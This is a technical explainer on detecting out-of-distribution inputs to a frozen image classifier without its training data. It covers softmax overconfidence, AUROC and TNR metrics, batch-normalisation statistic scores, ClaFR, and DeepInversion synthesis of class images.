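# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs without training data, using class statistics recovered from a frozen network

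## The problem: recognising unfamiliar inputs when the training data is gone

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained machine-learning model does not come from the same distribution as the model's training data. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters for image classifiers because a classifier returns an answer from a fixed list for any input. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object will also assign an X-ray or a blank frame to one of those ten kinds. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (Begon and Geurts) lists faulty equipment, user mistakes and malicious intent among the ways such inputs reach a deployed model.

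Many detectors compare a new input with statistics of the training images. A data-free detector does not have those images and uses only a frozen network, which is a trained classifier whose weights the operator can read but does not change.

### Near and far: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, its test images are ID. CIFAR-100, which shows objects from 100 other classes, and SVHN, which shows house numbers, commonly serve as OOD inputs.

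*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, classes CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes in content because they also show particular objects, such as bottles or apples. Far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes, and differ from the training images in both meaning and low-level statistics. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined the categories slightly differently, with near-OOD images differing only in meaning and far-OOD images also coming from an obviously different visual domain. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023), which introduced a later data-free method, keeps the split by content.

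The split is less clear for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes. For this dataset, Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD collections by how well existing detectors identify them, so "near" means little more than "hard to detect".

A change of appearance alone does not make an image OOD in this literature. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class, because its correct label is one of the classifier's classes. A dataset meant to be OOD can also contain ID images if its labels overlap with the classifier's. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, their other near-OOD collection for CIFAR-10, because the images overlapped with CIFAR.

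### Why a classifier is confident about images it should not recognise

A classifier ends with one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. With ten classes, if one logit is 5 higher than the other nine, which are equal, its class gets a probability of $1/(1+9e^{-5})$, or about 94%. Ordinary training rewards such gaps on the training images and does nothing to prevent them on other inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to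 a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the most common type of network can assign arbitrarily high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. These networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the top logit's lead grows in proportion to the factor, and the top probability tends to 1.

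Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but experiments in the same paper suggest that the weakness carries over. A CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence on noise images when their pixel values were multiplied by a median factor of 8.1. After clipping to the valid pixel range, 99.9% of these images still received more than 95% confidence. Natural images gave less extreme results, with a mean top probability of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on SVHN's house numbers, which are unrelated to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 76.4% on CIFAR-100's objects. Newer work, including *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026), still starts from the same weakness.

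### Why the training data may be missing

Many developers release a model "as is", without planning for OOD detection, so whoever runs it must add detection later. By then the training images may be unavailable. Begon and Geurts give four reasons: privacy rules, as with medical records; the size of the dataset; a company's reluctance to share data with competitors; and loss, through carelessness or lack of storage. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the data-free detector C2IR in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing*, single out datasets that businesses made for themselves.

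What an operator can build depends on what remains:

| Access | What the operator holds | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD data | Training images and examples of unwanted inputs | Training a detector to separate the two, and tuning every setting |
| ID data only | Training images | Measuring normal activations, and setting a threshold with a known acceptance rate |
| A few samples | Some inputs collected after deployment | Adjusting a threshold and perhaps a few weights |
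| Network only | The weights and other stored values | Computing scores, with no real examples to tune them on |

Access to examples of OOD inputs may help less than expected, because the examples help most when future OOD inputs resemble them, and an operator can seldom predict what a broken camera or a careless user will send.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade a detector

Nearly every detector computes a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. In this report, a high score means the input is anomalous, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) > \gamma$ and accepts it otherwise. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more in-distribution ones.

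Two measures of detector quality are common in the literature. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one. The TNR at 95% TPR counts ID inputs as positives. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector rejects (the true negative rate) when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs (the true positive rate).

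Suppose 20 ID inputs score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD inputs score 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD input has the higher score in 8 + 15 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 82 of them, so the AUROC is 82%. A threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs (95%). Three of the five OOD scores lie above it, so the TNR at 95% TPR is 60%.

The AUROC can be high even when the threshold rejects no OOD inputs. If all five OOD inputs scored 18.5, each would be ranked correctly against 18 of the 20 ID inputs and the AUROC would rise to 90%, but the same threshold would reject none of them. An operator who needs a working alarm should therefore check both figures.

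Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positive. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus the TNR. Zhang and colleagues report a measure of the same name but count OOD inputs as the positives, so the detector must catch 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positives are ID inputs it wrongly flags. The AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive. It also suits the data-free setting better, because finding the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires ID inputs. Begon and Geurts report only the AUROC for this reason.

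### Three scores that need only the network

The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel as a baseline, is one minus the **maximum softmax probability**, $S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. The top probability tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ID ones. Thresholding relies only on this difference, so it can work even though Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the top probability is a poor guide to confidence by itself. The score has no settings and requires almost no computation beyond the prediction.

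**ODIN**, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds two steps. It divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The detector then takes the maximum softmax probability of $\tilde{x}$ as its score. The shift tends to raise this score more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. A high temperature such as 1,000 keeps the softmax from saturating, so its output varies almost linearly with the top logit. ODIN needs a gradient for every input, and it is data-free only if $T$ and $\varepsilon$ are not tuned on data. Liang and colleagues chose both using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD collection. Begon and Geurts include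 ODIN in their data-free comparison only with default values.

The **energy score** uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

usually with $T = 1$. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that ordinary training pushes the energy of training images down, so OOD inputs should tend to have higher energy. They also show what the softmax throws away. At $T = 1$ the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the top logit. For ID inputs the first tends to be low and the second high, and the two partly cancel. In one of their examples a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are almost impossible to tell apart. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

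The sign is easy to get wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, prints the same formula but gives OOD inputs the lower energy, probably because Liu and colleagues plot the negative of the energy, which is higher for ID inputs.

All three scores depend on the network's final outputs. According to Hein and colleagues, no method that relies on those outputs can identify the extreme inputs described in their theorem.

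### What detectors with real data measure

The alternative is to examine the network's intermediate layers. Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. An OOD image may produce unusual activations in these layers even if the network's final prediction is confident.

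Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. Write $h(x)$ for the list of features at some layer, such as the average activation of each channel. From the training images they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for every class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary with one another. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

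$$d(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each deviation by the normal spread. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 4 in a feature with variance 4 adds $16/4 = 4$ to the distance, while the same deviation in a feature with variance 16 adds only 1. If two features normally rise together, the distance is larger when one rises and the other falls than when both rise by the same amounts. Lee and colleagues repeat the calculation at several layers and take a weighted sum of the results, fitting the weights on validation samples.

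A second family of detectors examines correlations between channels more directly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) arranges a layer's activations in a matrix $F$, with one row per channel and one column per position, and computes the Gram matrix $G = FF^{\top}$. The entry for two channels is large when both are strongly active at the same positions. For each class, the method records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigned to that class.

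The detector then compares a new input's values with the ranges for its predicted class. A value inside its range adds nothing to the score, and a value outside adds its distance from the nearest bound, divided by the size of that bound. For a range from 2 to 10, a value of 12 adds $(12-10)/10 = 0.2$. The detector divides each layer's total by that layer's average total on held-out ID images, then sums over layers. Sastry and Oore also use "higher-order" versions, which raise the activations to powers of up to 10 so that the strongest ones dominate. An image classified as a dog gets a high score if its internal correlations are unlike those of other dog images.

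The Gram method needs no OOD examples, but both methods need the training images, sorted by class.

### What batch normalisation leaves in the file

A frozen network does carry some statistics of its training data, as a by-product of batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique to make training faster and more stable. Training proceeds in small groups of images called mini-batches. For each channel, a batch-normalisation (BN) layer computes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of the activations over all images in the mini-batch and all positions in the grid. With 128 images and a grid of 32 by 32, that makes 131,072 values per channel. The layer then standardises each activation $a$ and applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, both learned in training:

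$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{output} = \gamma\,\hat{a} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

After training, the result for one image should not depend on which other images happen to accompany it. The layer therefore switches to a fixed mean and variance that stand for the training data as a whole. Networks commonly accumulate these as running averages, updated after every mini-batch:

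$$\text{stored mean} \leftarrow \lambda \cdot \text{stored mean} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{batch mean}$$

The variance follows the same rule. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a stored mean of 2.0 and a batch mean of 3.0, the new stored mean is 2.1. At this setting, a batch has about half a percent of its original weight after 50 further updates, so the stored values describe the data as the network processed it near the end of training.

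After training, the file keeps four batch-normalisation numbers per channel: the mean, variance, scale and shift. It doesn't keep the covariances between channels, which Ioffe and Szegedy left out because they take a lot of computation and are unreliable in small batches. The mean and variance are computed over all classes together, which can hide differences between classes. If a channel averages 1 on birds and 9 on trucks, and the two are equally common, the stored mean is 5. An input with an activation of 5 then looks ordinary, although it resembles neither class.

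For a layer with 64 channels and a task with ten classes, a Mahalanobis detector built on channel averages needs a mean for each channel in each class, 640 in total, and 2,080 distinct covariance entries. The batch normalisation (BN) layer stores only 64 means and 64 variances, which do not distinguish between classes. The network's weights were also learned from the training data, and they do distinguish between classes. The question is whether the missing class statistics can be recovered from the frozen network, and whether they are accurate enough to replace those computed from real images.

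## Reading stored statistics directly, without synthesising anything

Before synthesising any images, an operator can try to use the stored BN means and variances and the final-layer weights directly from the network file. Several detectors do this with little more computation than a prediction needs. A method based on inversion has to outperform them to justify its extra computation.

### Integral probability metrics

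Comparing new inputs with stored means is a special case of a general way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Choose a family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that each turn an input into a number. For every function, compare its average under one distribution with its average under the other. The largest difference is the integral probability metric (IPM):

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P) = \sup_{\varphi \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\varphi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\varphi(x)] \Big)$$

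Here $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the distribution of the new inputs, and "sup" means the largest value over the family. Each $\varphi$ is called a witness function.

Suppose the family has only two functions, an image's average brightness and its share of blue pixels. Training images average 0.5 for brightness and 0.3 for blue pixels, and new images average 0.5 and 0.6. The IPM is the larger of the two differences, which is 0.3 for blue pixels. If the family contained only brightness, the IPM would be 0 even though the distributions differ.

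Richer families give well-known distances, such as the total variation distance for functions with values between −1 and 1 and the Wasserstein distance for functions whose slope never exceeds 1. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) shows that an IPM measures how well a classifier restricted to the same family could separate the two distributions, so a large IPM means that some function in the family would make a good detector.

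Searching for that function is the computationally demanding part. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detectors based on IPMs usually needed batches of 50 or more images and over 1,000 iterations per batch.

### Neural Mean Discrepancy

Dong and colleagues skip the search. A trained network already has thousands of functions that turn an image into a number, namely its channels, and Neural Mean Discrepancy (NMD) uses these as the witness functions. Number the channels of all BN layers from 1 to $J$. Let $a_j(x)$ be the average activation of channel $j$ over all positions for image $x$, measured just before normalisation, and let $m_j$ be the stored mean. For a batch $B$ of $n$ images:

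$$\mathrm{NMD}_j(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in B} a_j(x) - m_j$$

The simplest score is the mean absolute value of these differences over all channels. It isn't strictly an IPM, because it averages over the channels instead of taking the largest difference. It relies on the assumption that a network trained on ID images has channels whose averages differ between ID and OOD inputs.

As a proof of concept, Dong and colleagues tested a ResNet-34, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 batches from the CIFAR-10 test images and 100 from SVHN. With only four images per batch, the score separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.9%, without tuning or further training. A ResNet-34 with random weights failed to separate them even with eight images per batch, so the result depends on what the network learned in training.

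A short calculation shows why batches help so much. Let $V$ be the variance of the channel averages over ID images, summed over channels, and $T$ the same quantity for OOD images. Let $D$ be the distance between the average OOD image and the stored means. If the images in a batch are independent, the expected squared distance of the batch average from the stored means is

$$\text{ID: } \frac{V}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{OOD: } D^2 + \frac{T}{n}$$

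Take $V = 17$, $T = 3$ and $D^2 = 4$. For single images, the expected values are 17 for ID and 7 for OOD, so the OOD images lie closer to the stored means. For batches of four they are 4.25 and 4.75, and for batches of 16 about 1.1 and 4.2. Averaging reduces the differences between individual ID images, including those between classes, but not a shift that all OOD images share.

This benefit requires each batch to be entirely ID or entirely OOD. An ID batch must also mix classes, because a batch of only trucks keeps the truck class's offset. If one image in a batch of four is OOD, averaging reduces its effect to a quarter. *DisCoPatch* (2025), which also uses batch statistics, reports a near-OOD AUROC of 95.7% for batches of 32 and 99.3% for batches of 64, again with ID and OOD images in separate batches. Its scores depend on every image in the batch, so they can't identify a single OOD input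 in an ordinary stream.

For single images, Dong and colleagues replaced the plain average with a trained detector, because channels are correlated and differ in importance, which a plain average ignores. The detector, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, takes all $J$ differences as input and learns how to weigh them from labelled ID and OOD examples. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it reached an AUROC of 95.4%.

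The learned weights depended on the task. The first five layers were enough for the best result on SVHN, while each additional layer improved the result on CIFAR-100. This fits the usual view that early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to objects.

Dong and colleagues also tried to do without real OOD examples. They cut each training image into 16 blocks, shuffled the blocks, and used the results as artificial OOD images. The detector still reached 99.6% on SVHN but fell to 90.1% on CIFAR-100. This version needs the training images, so it isn't data-free. The stored means supply a reference but don't show which deviations from it matter.

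### The length and angle of the last feature vector

Begon and Geurts proposed scores, which they call indicators, for single images and with no data at all. Some of these use only the final layer. Let $u$ be the last feature vector, $w_k$ the weight vector of the predicted class $k$, and $b_k$ a constant. The top logit is

$$w_k^{\top}u + b_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos\alpha + b_k$$

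where $\alpha$ is the angle between $u$ and $w_k$. A well-trained network should give its training images a high top logit, which requires a long feature vector that points in nearly the same direction as the class's weight vector. This suggests two anomaly scores:

$$\mathrm{NORM}(x) = -\lVert u \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{ANG}(x) = 1 - \cos\alpha$$

Begon and Geurts expected NORM to be weak, because a long feature vector can raise all logits together. A variant called ANG++ computes the angle using only the features with positive weights for the predicted class. In common networks, the features are never negative but most weights are negative, so the full angle mixes evidence for the predicted class with evidence against it.

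Later research on "neural collapse" supports the use of the angle. Neural collapse is a pattern, often seen late in training, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and the class means line up with the classifier's weight vectors. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) bases a detector on this pattern. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the detector subtracts the mean training feature, then combines the alignment with the predicted class's weight vector and the length of the feature. An operator without data would have to estimate that mean.

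Length is the less dependable of the two. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that in some networks, natural OOD images tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, the opposite of what NORM assumes.

### Departure from the stored mean and standard deviation

Begon and Geurts also compare a single image with the BN statistics. Let $s_j$ be the stored standard deviation of channel $j$, and $r_j(x)$ the standard deviation of the channel's activations over the positions in image $x$. Two of their scores are the departure from the mean (DMS) and the departure from the standard deviation (DSS):

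$$\mathrm{DMS}(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{a_j(x)-m_j}{s_j}\right)^2, \qquad \mathrm{DSS}(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{r_j(x)}{s_j}-1\right)^2$$

DMS takes the same differences as NMD does for a batch of one, divides each by the channel's normal spread, and squares the results.

Begon and Geurts tested these scores on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD sets were random Gaussian noise, SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing), Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) and LSUN (scenes). The AUROCs below are percentages averaged over three trained networks.

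| Score | Noise | SVHN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 90.1 |
| NORM | 54.0 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| ANG | 91.8 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| ANG++ | 99.9 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| DMS | 100.0 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 69.4 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| DSS | 99.9 | 96.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
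| Sum of scores | 97.8 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 88.9 | 91.6 |
| Trained on both ID and OOD | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 90.8 | 96.1 |

The angle beats the maximum softmax probability on all six sets, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. NORM is weaker and unstable. Its AUROC on noise had a standard deviation of 33 points across the three networks. DMS detects noise perfectly but falls below chance on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, where it usually ranks the OOD image as more normal than the in-distribution one. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC on LSUN to 77.3% but reduce it to zero on noise. An operator without examples could not know which direction to use.

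Begon and Geurts add several scores together to try to avoid depending on any single one. To put the scores on a common scale, they feed uniform random noise through the network and use the mean and standard deviation of each score. They leave out the scores computed on raw pixels, and also ODIN because of the computation it requires. The sum includes DMS, yet it stays within five points of the trained detector on every set. That detector is an idealised comparison, because its training and test images came from the same OOD set.

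### Why OOD images can look more average than ID images

The reversal happens because the stored statistics pool the classes. In the earlier example, the channel averages 1 on birds and 9 on trucks, with a stored mean of 5. If the channel's average for each image has a variance of 1 within each class, the pooled variance is 17, ignoring variation across positions within an image. The gap between the classes contributes 16 of that. A typical bird then adds $(1-5)^2/17 = 0.94$ to the sum of squares, while an OOD image with an activation of 5 adds nothing. If the reference were the bird class alone, the bird would add nothing and the OOD image would add $(5-1)^2/1 = 16$.

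More generally, DMS tends to rank OOD images as more normal than ID images when their shift and spread together are smaller than the spread of the ID images, which includes the differences between classes. Gaussian noise shifts the channel averages so far that this doesn't matter, but photographs of other objects and scenes shift them much less.

The reversal also appears in a DenseNet-121, whose median DMS was 10.36 on CIFAR-10 test images and 9.63 on Tiny ImageNet. The reversal must arise inside the network, because a score of the same form computed on raw pixels gave AUROCs close to chance, 52.9% on Tiny ImageNet and 49.3% on LSUN.

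Neural collapse makes such a reversal likely in the last layer. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the class means then all lie at the same distance from the overall mean and are spread as far apart as possible. Once the features have gathered around their class means, hardly any ID images have features near the overall mean.

OOD images are under no such pressure. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that the features of OOD images concentrate around a separate point, and used distance from that point to detect them. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, spread and maximum of the activations are lower for OOD than for ID images in most feature dimensions. Lower activations can put an image nearer the pooled mean, although the pooled mean need not be the point that Huang and colleagues describe.

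These findings mostly concern the last features, whereas DMS covers every BN layer. Begon and Geurts computed DMS over the input alone or over all layers together, so their results don't show which layers cause the reversal.

Class means may not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, *Mahalanobis++* shortened the features of OOD images and computed their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. All the images passed as ID when their features were half the original length, and they still did when the features were shrunk to zero.

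### Clipping activations to their stored range

BN statistics can also improve an existing score. A BN layer's output for a channel has a mean of $\beta$ (the learned shift) and a standard deviation of $\gamma$ (the learned scale) on the training data. In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) clip every output to the range $\beta \pm \lambda\gamma$ before computing the energy score. They argue that the network saw few extreme activations in training and handles them badly.

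On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 85.8% to 94.3%. On a CIFAR-10 network the gain was smaller, from 93.5% to 94.8%. Most of the ImageNet gain came from the last block of layers, since clipping only the three earlier blocks gave 87.6%. The method needs no images to run, but someone has to choose $\lambda$. A very large value leaves the energy score unchanged, and a very small one makes it less accurate.

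### ClaFR: how much of a feature the classifier can use

ClaFR (Classifier-based Feature Reconstruction) uses only the weights of the final layer, so it needs no BN layers. It relies on part of every feature vector having no effect on the logits. If a vector $v$ is orthogonal to all the class weight vectors, adding it to a feature vector $u$ leaves the logits unchanged, and so the softmax and energy scores are unchanged too.

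Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, turned this into a detector by measuring the share of a feature's length that the classifier can use. Their method added a term to the training loss, so it doesn't suit a network that is already frozen. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a similar idea to finished networks, in four steps:

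1. Arrange the class weight vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$ and compute its singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each singular value in $\Sigma$ gives the strength of the weights along one of them.
2. Keep the strongest directions, enough to account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. Call the resulting matrix $U_M$.
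3. Scale the input's last feature vector to length 1, giving $\hat{u}$.
4. Project $\hat{u}$ onto the retained directions and measure what is lost:

$$e(x) = \lVert \hat{u} - U_M U_M^{\top}\hat{u} \rVert = \sqrt{1 - \lVert U_M^{\top}\hat{u} \rVert^2}$$

A high reconstruction error $e(x)$ marks the input as anomalous. Suppose there are three features and the classifier uses only the first two. The vectors $(2, 2, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$ both have length 3, and reconstruction drops their third component, so their errors are 1/3 and 2/3. The retained space can be very small in a real network. The CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues has 512 features and ten classes, so at most ten directions remain.

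Their main results compare with the energy score as follows. All figures are percentages.

| Network and training data | OOD inputs | Energy: AUROC | ClaFR: AUROC | Energy: TNR at 95% TPR | ClaFR: TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.9 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Average of five sets | 86.0 | 89.3 | 49.2 | 58.2 |
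| MobileNet, ImageNet | Average of five sets | 75.0 | 83.6 | 28.5 | 45.8 |

ClaFR has the higher AUROC in every row, but on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, it rejects no more images than the energy score when both accept 95% of ID images.

Wang and colleagues trained both ResNets with contrastive losses, which pull images of the same class together in feature space. This could favour a method that relies on features being tightly grouped by class, and an operator who receives a finished network can't choose how it was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that many performed worse when the training differed from the standard recipe.

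ClaFR's lead is largest on the MobileNet, which had ordinary published weights, but part of that lead comes from a weak baseline. On the four OOD sets that both papers use, Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 81.5% for the energy score and 87.4% for ClaFR. Zhu and colleagues report 85.5% for the energy score on the same type of network, and 90.4% with clipping. The two papers may have used different versions of the weights, so this comparison is only approximate.

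ClaFR also measures only how much of a feature lies outside the retained space, not where it lies. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) found that the directions the classifier mostly ignores separate far-OOD inputs from ID inputs better than the full features do. Its method compares each input along these directions with the features of real training images, so it keeps 10% of the training set.

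### What the direct methods lack

In the last layer, ANG measures the angle between the feature and the weight vector of the predicted class, while ClaFR measures the angle between the feature and the space spanned by the weight vectors of all classes. A feature halfway between the bird and truck vectors can therefore have zero reconstruction error under ClaFR, even though it is typical of neither class. The methods based on BN statistics cover more layers, but they also pool the classes.

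| Method | Reference | Separate for each class? | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMD, DMS, DSS | Stored means or variances | No | All BN layers |
| Clipping | BN shift and scale | No | Last features |
| ANG, ANG++ | Weight vector of the predicted class | Yes | Last features |
| ClaFR | Space spanned by all weight vectors | No | Last features |

None of these methods has a reference for each class at each layer. Lee and colleagues, and Sastry and Oore, obtained such references from real training images. Chen and colleagues instead estimated class means from synthetic images. In their tests, these means detected OOD inputs better than the stored BN means did with every layer weighting they tried.

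## How a frozen classifier is inverted into synthetic images

To estimate class means without training data, an operator first needs images of each class. Inversion makes them by changing the input images, rather than the weights as in ordinary training, until the network gives the intended labels. Chen and colleagues call the resulting images impressions and use them to recover class-conditional feature statistics, which are summaries, such as means, of a layer's activations for each class. The standard inversion method for networks with batch normalization (BN) layers is DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019).

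### From noise to image, step by step

1. Fill a batch of images with Gaussian noise, so that every colour value of every pixel is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Choose a target label for each image, such as "bird".
3. Run the batch forward through the network, recording the logits and the activations that enter each BN layer.
4. Compute the loss, a single number that falls as the images come closer to meeting a set of requirements.
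5. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each colour value changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient.
6. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 3.

In its simplest form, the last step is

$$X \leftarrow X - \eta\, \nabla_X \mathcal{L}(X)$$

where $X$ is the batch of images, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Yin and colleagues use Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each value. They repeat the loop 2,000 times for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images, and 20,000 times for the larger ImageNet images. For ImageNet they also flip the images at random and shift them by up to 30 pixels before each forward pass, which discourages patterns that work only at one exact position.

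### The four terms of the DeepInversion loss

The loss adds four terms, three of them with a weight $\alpha$ that sets their importance:

$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(X, y) + \alpha_{\text{tv}} R_{\text{TV}}(X) + \alpha_{2} R_{\ell_2}(X) + \alpha_{\text{f}} R_{\text{feature}}(X)$$

**Cross-entropy** is $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the target label $y$. It rules out images that the network would assign to another class. Its gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the target class and $p_k$ for every other class. If all ten classes start at 10%, gradient descent pushes the target's logit up by an amount proportional to 0.9 and each of the others down by an amount proportional to 0.1. Once the target reaches 99%, the upward push is proportional to only 0.01, so this term hardly changes the image, even if the image still looks like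 noise.

**Total variation** measures how much an image differs from copies of itself shifted by one pixel. Penalizing it discourages speckle. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps between neighbours, so it gets a higher penalty than 0, 0, 1, 1, which has one.

**The L2 norm** is the square root of the sum of the squared colour values. It discourages extreme values, which could otherwise easily lower the cross-entropy because a ReLU network's confidence can keep rising as the input grows. This term seems to be the least important of the four, since Yin and colleagues list zero among the weights they used for it on ImageNet.

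**The feature term** compares the batch with the stored BN statistics:

$$R_{\text{feature}}(X) = \sum_{l} \lVert \mu_l(X) - m_l \rVert_2 + \sum_{l} \lVert \sigma_l^2(X) - v_l \rVert_2$$

For each layer $l$, $\mu_l(X)$ and $\sigma_l^2(X)$ contain each channel's mean and variance over the batch, and $m_l$ and $v_l$ contain the stored values. This term penalizes smooth, correctly classified images whose activations are unlike those of the training data. The label alone allows many such images. For example, cross-entropy does not directly constrain the part of the final feature vector that has no effect on the logits.

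The feature term uses statistics pooled over all classes, but the aim is to recover statistics for each class. In the earlier example, a channel averages 1 on birds and 9 on trucks, with a stored mean of 5 and a stored variance of 17. If every image in a batch has an activation of 5, the batch matches the mean, but the feature term penalises it because its variance is 0. A batch with half its images around 1 and half around 9 matches both statistics, whichever class has the higher values. Cross-entropy can assign the higher values to trucks, because the weights of the later layers make a high value count as evidence for "truck". The class-specific values therefore come from the weights, and the BN statistics keep them at a realistic scale.

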